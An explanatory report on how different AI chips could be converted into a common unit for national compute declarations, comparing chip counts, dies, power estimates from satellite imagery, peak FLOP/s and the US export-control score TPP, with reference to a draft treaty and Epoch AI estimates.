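# Units for adding up different AI chips in national compute declarations

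## What a national compute declaration has to add up

A national compute declaration would be a formal statement by one state to others of what AI chips it holds. "Compute" means computing power. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for matrix arithmetic, which involves multiplying and adding large grids of numbers and makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. AI chips differ so much in speed, memory and the links between them that one stock of 100,000 may be several times as capable as another of the same size. A single national total therefore requires a unit of account, a common measure into which each chip model can be converted.

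Chips attract interest partly because there is little else to measure. Algorithms and data leave little physical trace, whereas the largest training runs need thousands of expensive processors in buildings that draw a great deal of power. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls monitoring training compute the most straightforward verifiable limit on advanced AI. The supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

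That concentration helps with chips that have yet to leave the factory. Chips already in use are harder to control, and Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would cover most of them through declarations that states make when they join an agreement. Their summary of counts by the research group Epoch AI suggests what such declarations might add. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Its catalogue of large data centres covered the sites of only 15% of the chips.

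Such a declaration would need to be verified. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips against the state's own report and install cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many data centres work as one and a covert site may be hard to find.

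Nuclear arms control offers a long precedent for this pairing of self-report and inspection. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nonproliferation treaties require most states to declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors check these declarations by taking measurements on site. Under some arms-limitation treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) also reported the number, type and location of their treaty-limited weapons. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these systems, but an earlier nonproliferation system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Chip declarations would have the same weakness whatever unit they used, because a unit measures only the chips that are declared.

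As of early December 2026, no agreement in force requires any state to declare its AI chips. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on a dialogue about AI (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Both governments describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, their leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and they expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington planned to press G20 members at that summit not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

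The San Francisco Declaration, also from November, instead aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the United States and nine partners, but not China, as signatories.

Draft text does exist, and the fullest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out articles, definitions and numerical limits, but concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms for checking compliance vary in maturity and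 need further research and testing.

A declaration that only lists chips doesn't need a common unit. The MIRI draft calls for each party to register its larger clusters by location, chip type and quantity, and an inspector can check that register line by line without adding anything up. A unit becomes necessary when someone wants to compare a party's total with a rival's or check it against a limit. Then 40,000 chips of one model and 90,000 of another have to be converted into a single number, and its size depends on what the unit measures.

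### What a datasheet measures

Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is a convenient example for explaining the quantities because several proposals and estimates use it as their reference chip. It comes mainly as an SXM module, which plugs into Nvidia's own server boards, or as a slower PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot. The figures below are for the SXM module unless the text names the PCIe card.

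A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations it can do each second. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers (the computer's form of scientific notation). An H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s, on 16-bit numbers. FLOP without the "/s" is a quantity of work, such as the total arithmetic in a training run.

The number format is the way a chip encodes each number, and its name gives the length in bits. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits, and INT8 holds whole numbers in 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process more of them per second. The H100 does 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8, twice its FP16 rate.

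Makers often advertise a still higher rate that relies on sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip zeros when a model's numbers contain them in a suitable pattern. On Nvidia's chips, sparsity doubles the rated speed. The dense peak is the rate without it. Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, the H100's predecessor, lists both rates, 312 TFLOP/s dense and 624 with sparsity. The H100 datasheet lists only the sparse rate for FP16, 1,979 TFLOP/s, so the reader has to halve it to get the dense peak of 989. The number 989 does appear on the sheet, but as the sparse rate for a different format, TF32. A state that copied the printed FP16 figure into its declaration would double its total.

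Even the dense peak is an upper limit. Real programs run below it because chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that a program achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization when they estimate what training runs cost.

Memory capacity is how much data a chip can hold in its own memory, which is 80 gigabytes (GB) on an H100. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that define it, takes 140 GB in FP16, so it needs at least two H100s. In FP8 it takes 70 GB and fits on one, with little room to spare.

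Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data between that memory and its arithmetic units. The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, so reading its full 80 GB once takes about 24 milliseconds. This limits decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because a standard model has to read all its parameters for every token. One H100 full of parameters can therefore give a single user at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. It can produce more tokens in total by serving many users at once, because they share each read of the parameters. Prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, handles many tokens together and depends more on arithmetic speed.

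Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. An H100 can exchange 900 GB per second over NVLink, Nvidia's link between neighbouring chips, and 128 GB per second over the standard PCIe connection. Large training runs split one model across thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links leave chips idle. Finally, each H100 draws up to 700 watts of power, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

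The table compares four Nvidia products using figures from Nvidia's A100 and H100 datasheets. The column for Total Processing Performance (TPP), the score used in US export controls, is calculated by multiplying the dense rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the format.

| | A100 40 GB SXM | A100 80 GB SXM | H100 PCIe | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
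| Dense FP16, TFLOP/s | 312 | 312 | 756 | 989 |
| Dense FP8, TFLOP/s | not listed | not listed | 1,513 | 1,979 |
| Dense FP4, TFLOP/s | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 12,100 | 15,824 |
| Memory capacity | 40 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.56 TB/s | 2.04 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| NVLink interconnect | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
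| Maximum power | 400 W | 400 W | 300–350 W | 700 W |

Chips with the same product name can differ in performance. Ten thousand H100 PCIe cards are equivalent to about 7,600 H100 SXM modules in FP16 arithmetic and about 6,000 in memory bandwidth, but a declaration that listed both only as "H100" would count them as equal.

The spread is wider across generations. The 80 GB A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 SXM by dense FP16 arithmetic, 0.61 by memory bandwidth, 0.67 by interconnect, and exactly 1 by memory capacity or a plain count. The choice of unit can even reverse the ranking of two chips. The H100 card does about 2.4 times as much arithmetic as the 80 GB A100 module, but the A100 has slightly higher memory bandwidth. All four products are an easy case because they come from one maker and two successive generations.

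### Three jobs for a unit

The first use for a unit is to let governments or outside analysts see which of two countries has more compute, and by roughly what factor. A rough unit can be enough for this, because an error that scales both totals equally cancels out of the ratio. If every chip in the world achieved half its dense peak, totals based on dense peak would be double the real figures, but their ratio would still be right. The comparison becomes misleading when the error falls mainly on one side, for instance because one country's chips have high rated speeds but immature software.

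The total has to meet more requirements when national stocks are capped. Its absolute size matters, and so do the incentives it creates, since a state close to its limit will look for chips that do the most useful work per declared unit. How well the total works also depends on the purpose of the cap. Scher and colleagues want to stop training runs larger than 10^24 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s at full dense FP16 speed could do that much arithmetic in under three hours, and sixteen of them would need about two years. A total in operations per second therefore shows how quickly a state could break the rule if it used its declared chips for a forbidden run. The same total would be a weaker guide for a rule about how many copies of a finished model a state may run at once, because decode depends heavily on memory.

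The remaining job, which comes before the other two, is to decide which groups of chips at a single site a state must declare. MIRI's draft sets the threshold for what it calls a covered chip cluster at 16 H100-equivalents, measured by arithmetic or by memory. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private individuals would fall below the threshold. Those chips would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP, the amount at which the draft starts to require approval for training. The threshold also has to be low enough that a state cannot easily assemble a forbidden project from many small sites that each stay under it.

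At this local level, the choice of measure changes who has to report. Seventeen 80 GB A100s in one room come to only 5.4 H100-equivalents by FP16 arithmetic, so they would not have to be declared under a test of speed alone. But they hold 1,360 GB of memory, more than the 1,280 GB in sixteen H100s, so they must be declared under the memory test. Scher and colleagues added memory to the threshold to hinder illicit distributed training. For computing capacity in general, the same draft uses operations per second as the main measure and holds that memory and other properties matter less.

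A low threshold also makes declarations harder to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. That detection limit is about 600 times MIRI's threshold, so other states would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections over most of the range in which the draft requires a declaration.

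Someone must also decide which processors count as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to name certain chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. The MIRI draft instead applies the threshold to any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI, because its drafters see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. This broader rule is harder to evade by relabeling a product, but it requires a unit that gives sensible values even for hardware that wasn't designed for AI.

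### Six tests

A unit can do one of these jobs well and another badly, so it helps to put the same questions to every candidate.

1. *Does it add up sensibly?* Any quantity on a datasheet can be summed, but the sum may describe nothing real. Scher and Thiergart discuss groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and links to the outside so slow that they carry text but cannot support joint training. A thousand such groups contain 128,000 chips and have a huge combined FLOP/s figure. They could answer a great many questions at once, and they could not efficiently train one large model together.

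2. *Does it track useful capability?* The answer depends on the use. Training and prefill reward arithmetic, while decode rewards memory bandwidth. A measure that fits one of these closely will misprice chips that makers have designed for the other.

3. *Can an outsider check it?* Inspectors can count chips and read model names. Rated speeds need a trustworthy datasheet or a test on the chip itself, and utilization needs access to the work that the chip is doing, which its owner may want to keep secret. The easier a quantity is to check, the less it tends to reveal about what the hardware can do.

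4. *Can a state meet it on paper by redesigning a chip?* The two A100 modules show how much room there is. Nvidia doubled the memory and raised memory bandwidth by 31%, and the TPP stayed at 4,992. It had ordinary commercial reasons for doing so, but a state under a cap in TPP could order the same kind of change on purpose and gain capability that its declaration would not show.

5. *Does it survive new generations?* The A100 datasheet lists no FP8 rate, and the H100 datasheet lists no FP4 rate. A unit that fixes one format forever will miss the gains that makers find in shorter ones, and a unit that moves to the newest format has no published score for older chips. Somebody has to have the authority to revise the rule, and every revision changes the totals that states have already declared.

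6. *Would rivals accept it?* Scher and colleagues call the H100 a "fine and precedented measuring stick", but it is also an American product, and a Chinese negotiator may ask why a Huawei chip should count as a fraction of it. The question grows sharper as the two stocks diverge. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026, in remarks that AsiaOne carried, that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few because the country was trying to build its own chips. Baker's history of nuclear negotiations suggests what else would weigh on the talks: states pressed to protect commercial secrets, to limit costs and to keep their industries competitive, and a unit that needs detailed performance data from each chipmaker touches all of these concerns.

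## Counting chips, dies and megawatts

The simplest total is the number of chips. Inspectors can count modules, read model names, and compare serial numbers with the maker's sales records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and having producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry whose entries inspectors would check against factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase data of large cloud companies. A state that understated its count would then contradict records that other companies and governments also hold.

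The trouble is that a total of unlike chips is a poor guide to capability. Two imaginary stocks, with speeds from Nvidia's datasheets, illustrate this:

| Stock | Chips | Dense FP16 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| State A, all A100 80 GB SXM | 30,000 | 9.4 million TFLOP/s |
| State B, all H100 SXM | 10,000 | 9.9 million TFLOP/s |

State A declares three times as many chips but has slightly less arithmetic capacity. If it replaced every A100 with an H100, its arithmetic capacity would more than triple, but its declaration would not change.

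Chip counts can understate the difference in computing capacity between data centres. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee had 550,000 Nvidia GPUs deployed in September 2026, according to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation in November. The American site has just under five times as many chips but, by Cottier and Bye's estimate, about fourteen times the computing capacity.

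### What counts as one chip

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished part that goes onto a circuit board, and it can contain several dies along with their memory. The H100 has one processor die per package. The Blackwell generation that followed it has two, joined by a fast link so that they work as one GPU.

Nvidia has switched between counting packages and counting dies. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 packages inside. In March 2025 it announced that it would count dies from the next generation, Rubin, onwards, so the Rubin rack was called NVL144 even though it still held 72 packages (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025)). Chief executive Jensen Huang apologised for the change on stage, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. In January 2026 the company returned to counting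 packages and renamed the Rubin rack NVL72 (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026)).

The larger labels survived with new meanings. Heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) traces the original name NVL576 to 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs with four dies each. In Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, the same name refers to eight racks of 72 GPUs. The Decoder also gives four dies for each Rubin Ultra, which makes it possible to compare the labels:

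| Label | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages, 144 dies | 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 dies |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 dies | 576 Rubin Ultra packages, 2,304 dies |

A declaration of "ten NVL576 systems" could therefore mean 1,440 GPUs or 5,760, depending on when someone wrote the definition.

Nvidia also sells "superchips", and lists each one in the Rubin generation as two GPUs and one ordinary processor. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that Microsoft's new sites would grow to hundreds of thousands of these superchips. Every 100,000 of them contain 200,000 packages and 400,000 dies. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a GB200 superchip from the Blackwell generation contains two B200 GPUs, but industry sources that report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s.

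Even a careful published index can misstate its own counting unit. The State of AI Report says that it counts Nvidia's combined processor-and-GPU products as "GPU dies", with one NVL72 rack equal to 72 GPUs. But a Blackwell NVL72 rack has 72 packages and 144 dies, so the two statements conflict. The index's entries show that it counts packages, since it lists Amazon's Project Ceiba as 288 racks and 20,736 GPUs, which is 72 per rack. The error is harmless in a chart, but in a treaty annex it would let a party cite the text in support of either of two totals, one double the other.

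Huawei's Ascend 910C also puts two dies in one package, whereas the older 910B has one. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the 910B by the end of March 2026. Those sales total about 1.5 million packages, or 2.4 million dies.

Counting dies instead of packages would not measure capability any better. The 910C and Nvidia's B200 would both count as two, although Cottier and Bye rate the B200 at more than three times the 910C's performance. The H100 would count as one, although they rate it above the 910C. Colossus 2 would still count as only about five times as large as Horinger, because nearly all the chips at both sites have two dies.

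Both rules would undercount wafer-scale chips. The American company Cerebras makes a single processor from most of a wafer, which could otherwise yield dozens of large dies, and either rule would count that processor as one. The State of AI Report lists OpenAI's January 2026 agreement with Cerebras as 750 megawatts and gives no number of chips.

### Which chips, and whose

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats defining a high-performance AI chip as the first step in building a registry. Gaming and workstation cards are hard to classify because they can run the same AI software as data-centre chips, only on a smaller scale. Published totals already combine these cards with data-centre chips. South Korea's announced 260,000 Blackwell GPUs, for example, include an unstated number of RTX PRO 6000 cards, a workstation line that Nvidia also sells for servers. A plain count would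 give each of those cards the same weight as a top data-centre GPU.

Scher and colleagues apply their threshold to a cluster's total capacity, without separating AI chips from other chips. A weak card raises the total only slightly, so how it is classified makes little difference. Their examples of clusters over the threshold include 24 H100s in one building, 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips and a Huawei CloudMatrix with 384 Ascends. The test does not count chips, so only a regime that already has some unit of capacity can use this solution.

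The draft's memory limit of 1,280 GB can also cover machines that nobody is worried about. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so 41 of them would just exceed the limit, with 1,312 GB. Read literally, the rule could require a state to declare a large esports venue. An exemption for gaming would fix this, but it would reintroduce a distinction between products, which the drafters wanted to avoid.

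The draft does not require parties to register smaller groups of chips, though it asks them to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Its drafters expect few of these chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters. A national total taken from those catalogues would still be a minimum.

Sources also differ on how to attribute chips. The State of AI Report assigns GPUs to their owner or operator and lists renters separately, while the MIRI draft makes each party responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction. Under the draft, GPUs that the Chinese company ByteDance rents from Aolani Cloud in Malaysia would belong in Malaysia's declaration, so a limit on China's stock would not cover them.

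The total also depends on when a chip starts to count, especially when companies are building quickly. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 100,128 deployed GPUs in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell line on 1 July 2026, another 308,640 in installation and 1.66 million announced. The announced GPUs can be left for a later declaration, but those in installation are already in the country and could be running within months. The MIRI definition would include them once enough are in the same place, because it covers chips whether or not they are running. The draft treats even broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

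### The register in the MIRI draft

Under Article V of the draft, each party would send a register of its covered chip clusters to a joint technical body within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and update it at least every 90 days. The entry for each cluster would list its location, chip type, chip quantity and interconnects, along with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist. Parties would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips. Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from fabrication until operators install them in a declared cluster.

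The register lists chips by model, so conversion to a common unit can come later. This order is sensible because governments could agree on what chips exist while still arguing about how much each model should count. If they later changed the conversion table, they could recalculate old totals from the same entries.

For that to work, the "type" has to be exact enough to separate a 40 GB A100 from an 80 GB one and an H100 card from an H100 module. Public announcements are often vaguer. The State of AI Report's entry for the Indian company NxtGen, for instance, is "over 4,000 Blackwell" GPUs, without specifying whether they are B200s or B300s. Even "B300" might not have been enough, because in 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell a one-die and a two-die version under that name. The manufacturer's full part number, listed with the number of dies, would be a safer entry. Laboratory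 tests would still be needed to check that a part performs as its datasheet specifies.

### From megawatts to compute

AI companies increasingly describe their plans in units of power. By July 2026, OpenAI had contracted for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, by Air Street Press's count. Unlike chip counts, power is something outsiders can estimate from overhead images. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building.

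Cottier and Bye used this to estimate the compute at Horinger. They began with high-resolution satellite images of the campus's three zones. They excluded the North zone because its buildings had few cooling towers, which made powerful AI chips unlikely. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South.

They then converted the cooling equipment into power. Epoch AI, where both work, has a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans. The next step is a simple formula:

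IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to servers and networking equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. For the four buildings, the result was 286 megawatts (MW).

This was the buildings' capacity, and not all of it was in use. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" around fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three buildings were operating and that the fourth would start by December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also applies a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the area, which seems to explain why it projects 216 MW for the four buildings rather than 286 MW. Its estimate for the three in operation is 170 MW.

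Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the models from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into operation four months after sale. This gave a mix of the 910C and 910B in the first building and only the 910C in the others. Epoch's method then divides power by the needs of each chip:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

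The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and memory, and the IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch combines the two into a factor of 1.74. The result was about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, which works out to roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

Finally, they counted each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures, and arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

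Some of that uncertainty comes from the cooling model. According to Epoch AI, product specifications would allow the true cooling capacity to be as little as half or as much as double the prediction. The model's predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the reference data. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

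Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model can't assess them. Epoch estimates that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

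### Equal power, unequal compute

Even a perfect measurement of power would not determine a site's compute, because chips differ in how much arithmetic they do per watt. The table divides Epoch's compute estimates by its IT power estimates for Horinger and for the Nebraska site described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, where several generations of Google's TPUs are in use. Here, one H100-equivalent is the 8-bit speed of one H100.

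| Site and date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 351 MW | 141,000 | 402 |
| Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Omaha, third quarter of 2028 (projected) | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,289 |

These estimates depend on assumptions about which chips each site uses, but the differences are large. A megawatt in Omaha already provides about 1.8 times as much compute as one in Horinger, and by 2028 it would provide nearly six times as much. Equal national limits in megawatts would therefore favour the country with the more efficient chips, which for now is the United States. The same limits would also allow more compute over time as operators replaced old chips. In Epoch's projection for Omaha, power rises by two thirds while compute rises 4.5-fold.

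A treaty that limits megawatts would have to specify whether the limit covers the whole facility or only its IT equipment. Epoch AI estimates that total facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power because of cooling and other overheads. If the limit applied to the whole facility, a state could install more efficient cooling and use the saved electricity to run more chips.

Power is more useful as a check on a register of chips. Inspectors can multiply the declared number of chips by the server power per chip, add Epoch's 14% for other IT equipment, and compare the result with what the site appears able to support. Satellite images alone leave a wide margin of error. If an estimate can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, a site that declared 113,000 chips could have another 45,000 without raising suspicion. On-site measurements should narrow that margin. In *Verifying International Agreements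 on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include power meters among the sensors that could show whether a site's declared computing work adds up to the expected total, but they caution that the method still has unsolved technical problems.

High-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that sit beside the processor dies, is another physical measure. The MIRI draft would have inspectors monitor the production of both memory and processors. Epoch AI uses memory to compare Huawei with Nvidia. In its projection, Nvidia's lead in usable memory supply shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a lead in total compute of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. If the two countries declared only their memory, the gap would appear to shrink by a factor of nearly seven, although the gap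 in compute had only halved.

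## Peak operations per second and Total Processing Performance

Rated speed directly measures how much arithmetic a stock of chips can do, unlike power or memory. Since 2022 the United States has used it to decide which AI chips need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, converts rated speed into a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP). Exporters already calculate TPP for the chips they ship, so it is the most developed candidate for a unit of account.

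### The formula

The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in the technical notes to 3A090, the control entry for AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do, in trillions per second. In each computation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. The formula for Total Processing Performance includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet.

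The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying an 8-bit number by a 4-bit one counts as an 8-bit operation. The length of the running total, C, makes no difference.

The H100 SXM's 989 trillion FP16 operations per second are 494.5 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. At FP8, it performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The two scores differ only because Nvidia rounds its figures.

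When number formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The H100 does 67 TFLOP/s in FP64, the 64-bit format common in scientific simulation, which would give it a TPP of 4,288. The main US threshold is 4,800, so an exporter who could choose the format could have used FP64 to avoid the strictest control on the H100.

The formula includes bit length because multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. Circuits that multiply one pair of 16-bit numbers can usually multiply two pairs of 8-bit numbers in the same time. Without a correction, the same chip would score twice as much in FP8 as in FP16, and older chips without an FP8 mode would look half as capable as they are. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this doubling, so a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

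The notes also define TPP as covering all processing units on the integrated circuit, so a processor with two dies gets the sum of both, and a wafer-scale processor's score includes the whole wafer. The national TPP would therefore be the same whether someone counts by package or by die.

The bureau needed two attempts to write this definition. The October 2022 version multiplied speed by bit length but measured speed in "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, without defining an operation. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote the notes with its technical advisory committee. Negotiators who adopted FLOP/s without similar notes would face the same ambiguity, and there would be less goodwill between the parties.

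### What a bare speed figure hides

When Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation in March 2024, it advertised 20 petaflops (20,000 TFLOP/s) per GPU. That figure was for FP4 with sparsity. In dense FP16, the same GPU does 2.5 petaflops, about 2.5 times the H100's speed. Comparing the advertised figure with the H100's dense FP16 rate makes the new chip look about 20 times as fast. The advertised figure is eight times the chip's own dense FP16 rate because sparsity doubles the rate and the shorter format quadruples it.

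If declarations were made in plain FLOP/s, each state could choose which figure in that range to report. Two states with identical stocks of Blackwell chips could honestly declare totals that differed eightfold.

TPP removes most of this freedom, because the notes allow only the dense rate. Halving the sparse rate gives the dense rate for the H100 but not for the B300, an improved Blackwell chip. In Nvidia's rack systems, each B300 does 20 petaflops of FP4 with sparsity and 15 without, so halving the sparse figure would understate its dense speed by a third.

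### Chips tuned for four-bit arithmetic

The bit-length correction works as long as halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The B300 and its successor, Rubin, do not follow that pattern. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for the SXM version of the H100 and for the rack versions of the other two.

| | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16, TFLOP/s | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
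| Dense FP8, TFLOP/s | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Dense FP4, TFLOP/s | no FP4 mode | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Score at FP16 | 15,824 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| Score at FP8 | 15,832 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Score at FP4 | none | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| TPP (highest score) | about 15,800 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

On the B300, going from FP8 to FP4 halves the number of bits but triples the speed, partly because a multiplier's silicon area grows faster than the length of its inputs. A linear correction for bit length therefore underestimates what designers can gain from short formats. Nvidia also gave up most of the B300's FP64 and INT8 capacity to make room. Rubin's largest speed increase, more than fourfold, is between FP16 and FP8.

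As a result, a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s by FP16 performance and 3.8 by TPP. A Rubin counts as 4 H100s by FP16 performance and 8.8 by TPP. The fairer ratio depends on the workload. FP4 is precise enough for much of the work of running finished models, and Nvidia also promotes it for training, but a laboratory that trains in 16-bit formats does not benefit from it.

The next table shows how this could affect an international ranking of three imaginary national stocks, one of them made up of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Cottier and Bye count that chip as 0.76 of an H100, which implies about 752 TFLOP/s in FP16 and twice that in INT8. The 910C has no FP4 mode, so 4-bit numbers run at its INT8 speed. The table gives speeds in millions of TFLOP/s.

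| Stock | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 Ascend 910C | 263 | 526 | 526 | 4.2 billion |
| 100,000 B300 | 250 | 500 | 1,500 | 6.0 billion |
| 60,000 Rubin | 240 | 1,050 | 2,100 | 8.4 billion |

In FP16, the Ascend stock ranks first and the Rubin stock last, with less than 10% between them. In TPP the order reverses, and the Rubin stock is twice the size of the Ascend stock. The chips are the same in both columns. A government with many older or Chinese chips would have reason to argue for FP16, and so would one with the newest Nvidia chips if the total were going to be capped.

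Fixing one format permanently would not end the dispute, because later chips can be much slower in that format. INT8 might have looked like a safe choice in 2022, since the H100 runs INT8 and FP8 at the same speed. But the B300 does only a few hundred trillion INT8 operations per second, so it would rank far below the H100 it was meant to replace if the unit were based on INT8.

Even the dense rate can be disputed. Besides the 35 petaflops in the table, Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops of FP4 for Rubin when it runs finished models, which it attributes to hardware that compresses data during the calculation. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 if that compression counts as a kind of sparsity, and 200,000 if it counts as ordinary dense arithmetic. Under the 2023 notes, which predate this feature, exporters must use the highest rate the maker claims but leave out sparsity.

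### Performance density and the small-chip loophole

A limit on the speed of each chip has an obvious weakness: a buyer can get the same total from more chips that each stay below it. The October 2022 rule left room for this because it controlled a chip only if the chip also had fast links to others. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link requirement and added a second measure, to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones:

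performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

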